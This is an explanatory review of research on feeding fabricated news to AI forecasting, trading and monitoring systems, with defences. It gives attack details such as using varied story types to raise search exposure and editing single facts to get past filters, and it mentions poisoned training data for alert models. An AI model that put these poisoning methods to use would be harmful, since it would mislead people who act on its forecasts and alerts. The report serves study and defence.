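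Some of those forecasts would have changed anyway. When the researchers ran the simplest forecaster twice with nothing added, about 12% of its forecasts crossed 50% between runs. Five even-handed articles on each subject, added as a placebo, moved 30% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above it. Small models tend to raise their estimates when they read more documents of any kind. The simplest forecaster's average forecast was 20% on questions where it kept no documents and 46% where it kept three to five.

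The false content of five articles therefore accounts for about 44 of the 74 percentage points. Lu and Zhang report no placebo for a single article, but its false claim probably accounts for between 26 and 44 of the 56 points, depending on whether the right comparison is the five-article placebo or the repeated run.

The claimed publisher made almost no difference. The average shift was 0.215 when the articles carried the names of major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure sites and 0.214 with outlets that were common in the archive. The forecasters worked from bullet-point summaries, which may often have left out the publisher's name. In Wang and Saxena's trading tests, a story lost its effect when its named source was removed. Lu and Zhang only swapped one source for another, so the two results are compatible.

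Another of the three forecasters kept only highly relevant documents, and at most five instead of ten. It was more accurate when not under attack, with a Brier score of 0.184 instead of 0.250. But five planted articles shifted its forecast more, by an average of 0.22 after subtracting the placebo's effect, compared with 0.18 for the simplest forecaster. The model rated the relevance of planted articles at 5.8 out of 6 on average and genuine ones at 3.4, so the stricter rule mostly removed genuine news. Planted articles filled an average of 3.7 of the five places, compared with 4.1 of ten under the looser rule.

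This explanation is plausible, but the test does not isolate the filter's effect, because the stricter forecaster was also told to give more weight to how often such events happen. Its reversal rate was 77%, compared with 74% for the other forecaster, and the difference could be chance.

### The Tether question

One question in the test was whether Tether, a company that issues a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, would become insolvent in 2025. The market price implied a 9% chance, and the simplest forecaster estimated 15%. After reading five fabricated articles, the forecaster raised its estimate to 95%.

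Tether did not become insolvent, so the forecaster's Brier score on this question rose from 0.15² = 0.0225 to 0.95² = 0.9025, about 40 times as high.

One of the fabricated articles reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy. Major financial news sites would have covered a real filing within the hour, so the lack of other coverage was strong evidence that the story was false. But the forecaster had no step for checking whether expected coverage was missing. In its reasoning, it treated the planted articles as confirmed and gave less weight to how rarely such companies fail.

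The shift in the Tether forecast was among the largest in the study, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect. The supposedly neutral placebo article about Tether described subpoenas from two regulators and a large shortfall in the company's reserves, which could easily have raised the forecast too. If other placebo articles were similar, subtracting their effect understates the attack's effect.

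None of the three forecasters was good to begin with. The simplest one scored 0.250, the same as always answering 50%. Because only 15% of the questions resolved as "yes", always answering 15% would have scored 0.127 and beaten all three.

### Stronger models

Zhang and Stadie tested much more capable models from five companies: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. When asked without search about events after the forecast dates, the models stated none of the outcomes correctly, except for one by Grok. The 183 stock questions were about price changes over one or five days. The 308 prediction-market questions covered sports, politics and economic releases.

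For each question, a separate model wrote one news report of an invented event. The reports about stocks gave no price or forecast, so the forecasting model had to infer how the event would affect the shares. In the first test, the researchers placed the false report first among the five passages the forecasting model read.

| | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate with the false report | 82% | 74% |
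| Reversal rate without it | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions changed by the false report | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions changed by a genuine article | 22% | 17% |

The 82% combines three of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 reversed 75% of the stock forecasts that had opposed the report, and Grok 4.20 reversed 97%. The reversal rate also varied by subject, at 88% for politics and 83% for economic releases but only 51% for sports.

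On a smaller set of questions, the researchers put a real news article in the same position as the false report, choosing one that the system had not retrieved. The real article changed about a third as many decisions, and it typically moved stock forecasts by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the false report. Most of the effect therefore came from the false report's claims, not from adding another document.

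The false reports described important events that pointed in a chosen direction, while the genuine articles were ordinary news, so the control doesn't show that false reports sway models more than comparable true ones. A true report of a large fine would probably have moved the forecast as much as an invented one, especially since the models could not reliably tell invented news from real news.

When a false article changes an AI forecast, the model's explanation usually cites the article. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, gave a small forecasting model one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the article's claim and cited the article on 81% of the questions. It mentioned the article but did not adopt its claim on 15%, and adopted the claim without mentioning the source on 2.5%. A reader of the explanation can therefore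 usually find the article behind a surprising forecast, but must still find out that it is false.

Missing news is harder to notice. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a genuine article, the forecast clearly moved in 460 cases. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary variation.

### How often a search finds the article

In their second test, Zhang and Stadie added the false report to the archive and let each system search for itself. Four kinds of simple forecaster found it in 2% to 4% of runs on stock questions. A fifth kind, which used the hybrid search that matches exact words as well as meaning, found it in 14.8%. That rate ranged from 7% to 29% across four two-week periods, depending on what else was in the news.

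The rebuilt versions of the two leading systems found the report far more often because they search many times in different words. On the 60 stock questions that all the systems attempted, a single hybrid search found the report 17% of the time. Ten independent searches would find it 84% of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84). The ten agents of the AIA Forecaster can run up to 60 searches between them, and the eight runs of the Grok system up to 48. Real searches overlap, so even dozens of them sometimes miss the report. The AIA Forecaster found it in 88% of runs and the Grok system in 90%.

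Publishing eight copies of the article instead of one helped the attacker very little, raising exposure from 21% to 28%. The copies resembled one another, so a search tended to rank them all highly or miss them all.

Four articles that told the same invented event as different kinds of story raised exposure from 25% to 59%, while four articles of the same kind left it at 25%. A question about a share price can lead the AI to search for the company's earnings, its competitors or the wider economy, and a varied set of articles is more likely to match one of those searches. The reversal rate rose from 26% to 42%, but this test had only 44 questions, too few to be confident of the increase.

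Lu and Zhang's forecasters retrieved planted articles much more often, in 84% of cases, although their archive was thousands of times larger. The forecasters kept the top 20 results instead of five. The planted articles also had less competition, because few genuine articles discuss whether the football club Nice will win the French league, while many discuss the shares of a large company. Zhang and Stadie's results support this explanation. Their simple forecaster found the false report in only 5% of runs on questions about whether a price would reach a certain level, because many genuine price reports ranked above it.

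### Combining exposure and following

The simple forecaster with the hybrid search reversed 76% of opposing stock forecasts when it found the false report and 20% when it did not. With exposure of 14.8%, the overall reversal rate is

0.148 × 0.76 + 0.852 × 0.20 ≈ 0.11 + 0.17 = 0.28.

About three-fifths of these reversals happened in runs without the report. Many stock forecasts are close to zero, so a small random change can turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. Publishing the report raised the reversal rate only from about 20% to 28%.

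If exposure were 88% and nothing else changed, the calculation would be

0.88 × 0.76 + 0.12 × 0.20 ≈ 0.67 + 0.02 = 0.69.

Nearly all the reversals would then come from runs that found the report. But the rebuilt AIA Forecaster's measured rate on stock questions was 33%, which implies it reversed about 35% of opposing forecasts after finding the report. Each of its agents reads about 22 passages instead of five, so a single report has less weight. The 88% also includes runs in which only one of the ten agents found the report and the other nine reduced its effect on the average.

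The table gives exposure first and then the reversal rate, with each system doing its own searches.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple forecaster, hybrid search | 17%, 33% | 23%, 16% | 33%, 31% | 28%, 30% |
| AIA Forecaster, rebuilt | 88%, 33% | 88%, 22% | 98%, 63% | 89%, 46% |
| Grok system, rebuilt | 90%, 41% | 85%, 26% | 97%, 74% | 83%, 57% |

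On stocks, the simple forecaster and the AIA Forecaster have the same reversal rate, but the false report probably accounts for much more of the AIA Forecaster's rate. Averaging makes forecasts steadier. When Zhang and Stadie repeated a test that took the median of eight forecasts, with no false report, only 9% of the opposing forecasts reversed. If the AIA Forecaster is about as steady, the false report raised its reversal rate by roughly 24 percentage points, three times the increase for the simple forecaster.

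The comparison is clearer for politics because prediction-market forecasts seldom reverse by chance. For the simple forecaster, the formula gives 0.33 × 0.88 + 0.67 × 0.05, or about 32%, close to the measured 31%. The two larger systems reversed 63% and 74% of the time, almost always because of the false report.

In one run, the Grok system forecast that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4% over five days. This was the average of eight internal forecasts, seven of which were positive. Then its own search found a fabricated report that a regulator had fined the company $2.5 billion. The average fell to −2.4%, and seven of the eight forecasts were negative.

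Averaging protects a system only if the false report leaves some of its forecasts mostly unchanged. When every agent's first search result contained the report, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing forecasts on the three models used in most of the tests, and 96% on Grok 4.20. The supervisor also gave little protection. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor replaced the agents' average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the false report, which its extra searches had also found.

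### Two articles that disagree

Some attackers may only want to make a forecast useless. In a test on 41 stock questions, two false reports pointing in opposite directions made the models less cautious than they were without false news, though Zhang and Stadie had expected the reverse. Without false news, 68% of the forecasts predicted a change too small to act on. That share fell to 30% with one false report and was 31% with two opposing ones. With two opposing reports, the typical predicted change was also almost twice as large as without false news.

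The attacker lost control over the direction of the forecasts when an opposing false report was also present. Forecasts then agreed with the attacker's report in 44% of cases, compared with 86% when it was the only false one.

In one test, a model read false reports that the chip maker Texas Instruments had won a huge supply contract and that the government had sued it for price-fixing. It forecast a rise of 4.0% when the contract came first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit came first. When it read neither report, it forecast a rise of 0.6%. Order usually mattered less than it did in this test. Coming first made a difference of about 9 percentage points on average, and the content of the reports decided the outcome in most cases.

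The models' written explanations mentioned the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction of the forecast. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in other systems that retrieve documents. Models that detected contradictory evidence did not necessarily handle it safely, and the gap widened with scale.

The answer format may explain part of the false confidence. The instructions required the models to always give the predicted return as a single figure, with no range. If a model's analysis points to either a jump or a crash in the shares, it can express that uncertainty only with an answer close to zero, which is also the answer for a quiet week. Forecasters that also give a range might respond more sensibly, but Zhang and Stadie did not test any.

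The AIA Forecaster was somewhat less affected because some of its agents chose opposite sides and partly cancelled each other out. Even so, the share of its forecasts that were too small to act on fell from 76% when neither false report was present to 61% when both were.

### Why average accuracy hides the harm

An operator might expect to discover an attack when the forecasts become less accurate. In Zhang and Stadie's stock tests, average accuracy hardly changed.

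| Stock questions | Correct direction without the false report | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 | 48% | 52% |
| 87 where the attacker's direction proved wrong | 50% | 15% |
| 96 where it proved right | 46% | 86% |

Let g be the share of forecasts that match the attacker's side, and h the share of questions on which that side is correct. The forecaster is right when it agrees with a correct attacker or disagrees with a wrong one, so its accuracy is g × h + (1 − g) × (1 − h). If the attacker is right half the time, accuracy is 50% whatever g is, so the attacker can control almost every forecast without changing average accuracy.

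Anyone who acts on the forecasts is then making the bets the attacker wants them to make. This is harmful even if the bets do no worse on average, because the attacker can choose which questions to attack and bet against the forecasts on those questions.

The harm stays hidden partly because these forecasters were only 48% accurate before the attack, no better than a coin toss. Lu and Zhang's results show that a drop in accuracy can reveal an attack on a forecaster with some skill. When they pushed every forecast to the opposite side of 50%, their best forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372. But when they pushed every forecast towards "no", their simplest forecaster's score improved from 0.250 to 0.217, because 85% of the questions resolved "no".

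Few attackers would target every question. Attacking only the Tether question in a set of 100 would raise the average Brier score by about 0.009. A confident mistake made without any attack would raise it by the same amount, and the operator would see the change only after the question had resolved and any bets had paid out.

### What the tests leave out

In all these laboratory tests, the researchers inserted the false articles directly into private archives of past news. A real attacker would have to publish a story and wait for a crawler to collect it. Zhang and Stadie did not test live search because that would have meant publishing false financial news on the open web.

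The exposure rate of about 90% is the least certain of the main results. Zhang and Stadie's archives held only a few thousand passages from two weeks of news, and a real search engine covers far more pages. They also rebuilt the two leading systems from published descriptions. Stadie helped design the original AIA Forecaster, which should have made the copy more faithful, but the copy does not use the original's search services. Alur and colleagues say the original searches high-quality news sources, so it might never find a false story on an unknown site. It would be more likely to find one on a paid press-release wire.

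The rebuilt Grok system may be less exposed to false content than xAI's own version. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI's version could also search posts on X, where publishing a false claim costs nothing. The same article describes a competing system, Cassi, that compares its forecast with the market price and reconsiders when they differ widely. That step might have caught the Tether error, where the forecast was 95% and the market price implied 9%, but neither attack study tested Cassi.

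Zhang and Stadie also tested each stock article before including it, and used only those that moved a separate model's forecast in the intended direction. This favours the attacker. A real attacker could do the same, but one who published a first draft without testing it would probably have less success.

The archives could not contain denials, because nobody outside the laboratory had heard of the invented events. In practice, Disney would deny a false report of a $2.5 billion fine within hours, and a forecaster that searched the next day would probably find the denial. False reports should therefore work best on forecasts that people act on quickly. They also had less effect on longer-range forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench stock questions, one false report reversed 72% of the simple forecasters' opposing forecasts for the next seven days, but 54% of those for the next 30 days.

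## Deceiving systems that watch wars, cyber threats and disease

AI systems that watch wars, cyber threats and disease outbreaks count events, draw maps or raise alerts. They rarely trade or bet, and a person usually decides what to do next. That person may have time to check a fabricated report, but an attacker also has more ways to do harm. The attacker could cause a false alarm that makes a government close a border, make the system miss a real event, or trigger so many useless alerts that analysts stop paying attention.

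### False alarms and missed events

Many alert systems score each report and notify an analyst when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real events but produces more false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 reports a month, ten of which describe real emergencies, and its analysts can check 60 alerts. With a low threshold, the monitor flags nine of the emergencies and 5% of the other reports, or about 50 false alarms. With a high threshold, it flags six emergencies and raises only ten false alarms.

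The low threshold catches three more emergencies but raises 40 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing an emergency is more than about 13 times as bad as checking a false alarm, which is surely true of an epidemic.

Now suppose an attacker publishes 200 alarming reports, of which half pass the low threshold and a fifth pass the high one.

| | Emergencies flagged | False alarms | Emergencies the analysts find |
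|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no attack | 9 | 50 | 9 |
| High threshold, no attack | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Low threshold, attack | 9 | 150 | About 3 |
| High threshold, attack | 6 | 50 | 6 |

With the low threshold, the analysts get 159 alerts but have time to check only 60, so if they choose at random they find about three emergencies. Raising the threshold makes the workload manageable again, but the monitor then misses four emergencies instead of one. The attack works without hiding anything, even if the analysts believe none of the planted reports. Real analysts would do better than chance, especially if the planted reports were similar enough to dismiss as a group.

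### Databases that count events

GDELT, the database of world events built from news coverage, is useful mainly for counting events. According to *Understanding peacefulness through the world news* (2021), software extracts events from news reports and gives each one a code from a standard list of types of conflict and mediation. The software also records the date, the place and the article's web address.

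Researchers turn these records into forecasts. *Forecasting Change in Conflict Fatalities with Dynamic Elastic Net* (2022) used GDELT to build 100 data series by weighting each of 20 event categories in five ways. One weighting was the Goldstein scale, which rates events from −10 to +10 by their potential to generate conflict or cooperation.

An event that several outlets cover can appear in GDELT several times, so the researchers had to identify individual events and count each one once. Suppose a district has 40 real events in a month, with an average score of −1. If ten sites carry a false report of a massacre, scored −10, and the database counts it ten times, the average falls to −2.8. If the database counts the report once, the average falls only to −1.2. The Pravda network publishes the same articles on dozens of sites, so it could cause this kind of distortion in any database that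 collects them.

Removing duplicate reports of a false event still leaves one record of it. *Predicting Country Instability Using Bayesian Deep Learning and Random Forest* (2024) lists automatic data confirmation as something event databases still need. Nobody appears to have published a test that planted false news in GDELT or a similar database, so it is unknown how often such a system would accept it. One false event should have little effect on a country's monthly count, but it could have a large effect on a system that raises an alert about a normally quiet district.

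### The Myrnohrad map

In November 2025 someone falsified a widely used map of the war in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, updates the map daily for policymakers, journalists and the public. The prediction market Polymarket also uses it to settle bets. One contract asked whether Russia would capture a road junction in the town of Myrnohrad by the end of November 15, New York time. According to the rules on Struct's market-data page *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the answer was "yes" if the map showed any part of the junction in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost the junction.

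Russian troops were on the outskirts of the town, and few observers expected them to take it that day. Then an edit to the map showed a Russian advance over the junction. The contract settled as "yes", and by the next morning the map no longer showed the advance.

Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that some bettors stood to profit by up to 33,000%, so they must have paid about 0.3 cents for each contract that paid out a dollar. It put the total staked at $1.3 million. Struct shows only $289,000 of trading by 576 traders in the November 15 contract, so the larger figure may include contracts on the same town with other deadlines.

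The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised. According to the statement, the edit was gone before the normal workday began on November 16 and did not affect any day's official assessment. The Institute now adds a note to the map whenever its staff are making changes, and another when the day's version is final.

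The timing of the edit remains unclear. The Institute dated it to the night of November 15 to 16, but 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed the capture just before 10:48 UTC on November 15. That was 5:48 a.m. in Washington, about 18 hours before the deadline.

The motive is also unknown. On November 18 the Institute removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that he had been fired. The Institute did not confirm this or say whether it had investigated. The published accounts contain no proof that the person who edited the map had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

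Some Polymarket users suspect there were other such edits. On October 29, just before another contract settled, the Institute's map showed Russia holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk, while two rival maps did not. This is weak evidence, because front lines are often uncertain and people who lose bets have a reason to suspect fraud.

The Myrnohrad edit was an insider's change to a trusted source, and no AI system is known to have been the target. It shows how automatic decisions can make a source worth corrupting. An error that lasted one night would have done most of the map's readers very little harm, but it became worth a lot of money once a contract's payout depended on the colour of one road junction. The contract's rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors", but it paid out anyway. The rules also named a second map, by the Ukrainian project DeepState, but only as a fallback if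 the Institute's was unavailable.

If an AI monitor traded or raised an alarm whenever a trusted page changed, anyone able to edit the page would face the same temptation. Checking the publisher's identity would not help, just as it would not have helped with the US energy secretary's false tanker post.

Publishers have little control over who relies on their work. The Institute told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting. In the same month, DeepState complained that a tool for Polymarket users was using its map without permission, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). The tool's makers apologised and removed it. At the time, Polymarket had nearly 100 active markets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake. By May 2026, people had bet more than $1 billion there that year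 on military decisions and outcomes, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026).

### Machine-written threat reports

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model could imitate the reports that cybersecurity monitors collect. They took GPT-2, an early model with 117 million parameters, and trained it further on 1,000 news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 reports on hacker groups. Then they gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and had it write the rest. One generated text falsely described APT41, a Chinese state hacking group, as based in Moscow.

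Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 56 texts without looking anything up. Half of the texts were fake. The professionals accepted 220 of the 280 fakes as true, or 79%, which is the study's best-known result. But they also accepted only 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74%). Their overall accuracy was 47.5%, about the same as guessing. (The paper also gives a figure of 36.8%, which contradicts its own counts.)

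The professionals therefore could not tell the real text from the fake by reading it, and they tended to trust both. The test doesn't show that the fakes would deceive an analyst at work, who could quickly find out that APT41 is Chinese.

Software that takes in such reports may not make that check. The researchers gave a fake passage about the hack of the software company SolarWinds to a program that builds a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "this campaign used this method". The program added two false methods to the graph alongside the real ones. A search for campaigns that used one of the false methods then returned the SolarWinds hack. This was a laboratory demonstration with a single example, so it gives no success rate.

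The passage was closer to nonsense than to a planned lie, but it still became a database entry that looked like any other. The Conversation's *Study shows AI-generated fake reports fool experts* describes how a false report about attacks on airlines could do more harm, by leading analysts to look for software flaws that don't exist while a real one goes unfixed.

More recent work uses stronger models. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, planted false information about well-known hacker groups in a collection of documents. They gave each document a credibility score, based largely on how much later documents supported it, and then asked a language model five questions. The model answered four correctly. On the fifth, about the purpose of a group called Scattered Spider, the search found only planted text and the model gave no answer.

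Giving no answer is better than giving a false one, but it would be enough for an attacker who wanted analysts to miss something. The test was also fairly easy, because Wikipedia and security companies had already published accurate accounts of most of these groups. A new threat has no such coverage and is a data void until somebody investigates it. This problem was known by 2018, when Khurana, Mittal and Joshi proposed in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* to check the reputation of sources, because news of software flaws tends to appear first in informal places.

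Training-data poisoning could also affect models that sort security alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrated this in the laboratory, but it used invented alerts that all had the same structure, while real security logs are much messier.

Models also make mistakes with genuine threat reports. A report on one attack often mentions other groups and earlier methods, and *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) explains that models confuse these with the report's subject. An operator who finds a false entry in a database therefore can't assume that someone planted it.

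### Disease surveillance

Disease monitors deliberately rely on unconfirmed reports because governments sometimes hide outbreaks and official channels are slow. About 65% of the first news of infectious disease events comes from informal sources such as the internet, according to *A Review of Evaluations of Electronic Event-Based Biosurveillance Systems*. The World Health Organization can begin a response to a suspected international emergency without official notification from the country concerned.

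*Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* warns that inaccurate reports can divert resources and lead to social disruption and unjustified sanctions. Developing countries with little capacity to investigate a rumour are most at risk. A fabricated report of an animal disease could therefore harm a country's exports before its laboratories disproved it.

A government that wants to hide an outbreak from outsiders could publish reassuring content. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* raises the possibility that propaganda could obscure reports of a new disease in countries that control the press and the internet.

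These systems have an advantage over a trading agent. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* describes a formal procedure in which staff select events and verify them. Doctors can also examine patients and test samples, and an attacker cannot fake those results by publishing an article. A single fabricated report is therefore more likely to waste investigators' time than to start an emergency response.

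Verification is harder during a real epidemic, when staff are busy and rumours are common. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* notes that social media can reveal an outbreak days or weeks before official systems do, but also spreads misinformation very quickly. As with event databases, no one appears to have published a test of how disease monitors handle deliberately false reports.

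### Whether AI favours the deceiver or the analyst

Unlike an outbreak, an adversary can deliberately mislead analysts, because it chooses much of what they can observe. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who imitates another group so that the victim takes countermeasures suited to the wrong opponent.

In *Military Deception*, RAND researchers Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that AI could help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching, although many military planners had for decades expected better computers to help the searchers. A country knows where its own forces are and can model how they look to an enemy's sensors, while the enemy has to work from incomplete and partly false data. Geist and Blumenthal proposed that AI could plan decoys, fake radio signals and real movements together, and called such a system a "fog of war machine". They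 think armies have made limited use of deception partly because they planned it haphazardly.

Edward Geist developed the argument in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. In his review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Herbert Lin (2025) explains Geist's two main reasons for doubting that more data will reveal the truth. The first is that some data will be false. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore and cannot get that theory from the same unreliable data.

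The second reason is that the work of combining observations can grow faster than computing power. Suppose three sensors each detect ten vehicles, and a program has to decide which detections belong to the same vehicle. There are (10!)² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ ways to match them. If the enemy adds two decoys that all three sensors detect, the number rises to (12!)² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁷, more than 17,000 times as many. A good program does not have to try them all, but no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly.

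Herbert Lin admires the book but notes that the mathematical result applies to the worst cases, and commanders may mostly face easier ones. He adds that an approximate answer may be good enough, and a computer can often find one much faster than an exact one. The first point is less reassuring when an opponent is trying to create hard cases. But decoys cost money, and a deceiver may not know which arrangement of them would defeat the other side's software.

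Other analysts expect AI to help the searcher. Herbert Lin cites Rose Gottemoeller and James Johnson, who fear that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence by making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, also expects hiding to become harder, but concludes that armies will therefore need more decoys and deception. Geist disagrees with him about how transparent the battlefield will be, but also expects deception to become more important.

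The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* describes AI as better and faster than people at finding objects in a cluttered background, but easy to fool. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, including Geist, recommended that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception.

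There is little experimental evidence to settle the argument. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a military exercise in which one side attempted nine feints. The software identified four and the human staff three. The difference is too small to show which was better, and both missed more than half.

Most of this debate concerns sensors and physical forces, so it applies only partly to AI monitors that read public text. Geist's point about false data applies even more strongly, because a fabricated report costs far less than a decoy tank. His point about computing power matters less, since matching news reports is usually easier than tracking hundreds of moving vehicles. Analysts can also check a published claim against evidence its author doesn't control, such as satellite images or hospital records. The deceiver's advantage is therefore probably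 greatest in the first hours, before that evidence arrives.

### Official warnings

Intelligence agencies call information from public or commercial sources open-source intelligence (OSINT). According to The Washington Times (2024), the American agencies' strategy for 2024 to 2026 called for new methods and training to deal with false content from generative AI. A June 2026 paper from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, uses the term "counter-OSINT" for manipulating open sources to weaken an opponent's decisions.

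In August 2026 Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, described AI as useful but vulnerable to deception, which he said could make a large war more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site KV, Bradley said AI could combine thousands of sources into one picture and update it every minute, and he credited AI models with helping to rescue the pilot of an F-15 shot down in April. But he also warned that deepfakes and generated text could make all incoming data suspect. Analysts might then reject true reports, so an attacker could make them miss real events without convincing them of false ones.

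China's armed forces are preparing to exploit this weakness, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). Troops training for "counter-AI warfare" learn to disguise vehicles from automated sensors, feed false data into an opponent's systems and overwhelm its computers with noise. They also practise recognising when their own AI is wrong.

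## Which defences work and what they cost

The simplest defence against planted content is to have a model check each article before a forecaster or trading agent uses it. Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones.

### Why most flagged articles are genuine

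If one article in 1,000 is false, a set of 100,000 contains 100 false articles, and the models flag 98 of them. They also flag 46% of the 99,900 genuine articles, or about 46,000, so only about 0.2% of the flagged articles are false.

Choosing a less suspicious model helps a little. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 92% of fabricated passages and 20% of genuine ones. If about one article in 1,000 were false, about 0.5% of its flags would be right. A detector that catches 98% of false articles could flag only about one genuine article in 1,000 if half its flags were to be right.

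False articles are more common among the passages a system retrieves for a question an attacker has targeted. In these tests they made up one passage in five, and at that rate about a third of the flagged passages are false. When the researchers told the models that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked it 94% of the time. The models can therefore tell which passage looks most suspicious, but not whether any of them is false. An operator never knows in advance that exactly one passage is false.

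A passage filter uses these judgments anyway. The forecasting model checks each retrieved passage, discards those it considers fabricated and forecasts from the rest. Zhang and Stadie's filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate on stock questions from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without any false report. It also discarded 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine articles with fresh news, which a forecaster needs most.

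With no attack under way, the filter made forecasts smaller. Only 37% of the forecasts that had been large enough to act on stayed that large and kept their direction. Average accuracy did not measurably fall, but this is weak reassurance because the forecasters were no more accurate than a coin toss even without the filter.

The filter was much less effective against genuine articles in which the researchers had changed a single fact. It removed 35% of these, and the reversal rate was 32% with or without it. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore alter genuine articles instead and still get some of the effect of an invented one, though less than half.

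Another kind of filter checks for signs that a machine wrote the text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict its words. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the planted articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that removed 5% of genuine news removed every planted article. But when the researchers made the generated text less predictable, the filter caught only 31% of it. The articles that got through still reversed 67% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% without a filter.

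Perplexity is also a poor indicator of whether a story is true, because people can write false stories without AI and honest publishers use AI to write true ones. A perplexity filter costs little to run and may stop careless attackers, but operators shouldn't treat a passing score as evidence that a report is true.

### Checking who published a story

Checking where a story came from avoids having to judge it by its text. The simplest check is an allow-list, which admits only articles from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang approved the 2,000 most frequent of the roughly 10,600 publishers in their archive. Five planted articles from obscure publishers then reversed 14% of opposing forecasts, about as many as changed by chance. When the researchers put the names of approved publishers on the same articles, they reversed 77%, as many as with no defence.

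The allow-list failed because the archive took each publisher's name from a label that anyone could fill in. A signed feed would prevent this. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature for each article, and the reader's software checks the signature with a matching public key. A forger without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. Verifying the domain is simpler, because the software only has to confirm that the article came from the publisher's web address. That check would have exposed the forged Vinci press release.

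Neither method would necessarily have stopped the false Associated Press report in 2013, because the hackers posted it from the agency's real account. A signature helps in such a case only if the publisher keeps its signing key where the intruder cannot reach it. Even then, as Wang and Saxena point out, a signature ties a report to its source without showing that the report is true.

Approved sources can also carry false content from outsiders. Zhang and Stadie point out that an allow-list would admit the paid press-release wires that their attacker could use. In 2021, a false release on one such wire, GlobeNewswire, announced a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin's price rose by about 30% before Walmart denied the claim. Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents act only on claims that the company concerned has signed, and give a filing number from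 the SEC's EDGAR database as an example. The agent must also check who made the filing, because in 2015 someone filed a false takeover offer for Avon on EDGAR and Avon's shares rose by 20%.

Strict provenance rules reduce coverage because they exclude genuine reports that carry no official signature, such as rumours about a company or local reports of an unexplained illness. Lu and Zhang found no loss of accuracy from their allow-list, but their forecaster was so inaccurate that it might not have shown one. Disease monitors would probably lose much more, since most first news of outbreaks comes from informal sources.

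An operator can apply an allow-list without controlling the search index if its search tool accepts a list of sites or returns web addresses that the operator can check. Signed news is harder to obtain because publishers have to supply it, and Wang and Saxena write that nobody has built the infrastructure yet.

### What a second report is worth

An operator can also wait until a second source reports the same event. Bayes' rule gives the value of doing so. It works with odds, which are the probability that the event happened divided by the probability that it did not. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the number of times likelier the report is if the event is real:

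new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company has gone bankrupt, so the odds are 1 to 99. Then a report of bankruptcy appears, and such a report is 20 times more likely if the company is bankrupt than if it isn't. The odds rise to 20 to 99, or 17%. A second, independent report with the same ratio raises them to 400 to 99, or 80%.

A copy adds no evidence, because a newspaper that reprints agency stories automatically will reprint a false one as readily as a true one. The copy's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a report that appears five times still gives a probability of 17%. A system that counts the five as independent multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 20 five times, which gives odds of 3.2 million to 99, or a probability above 99.9%.

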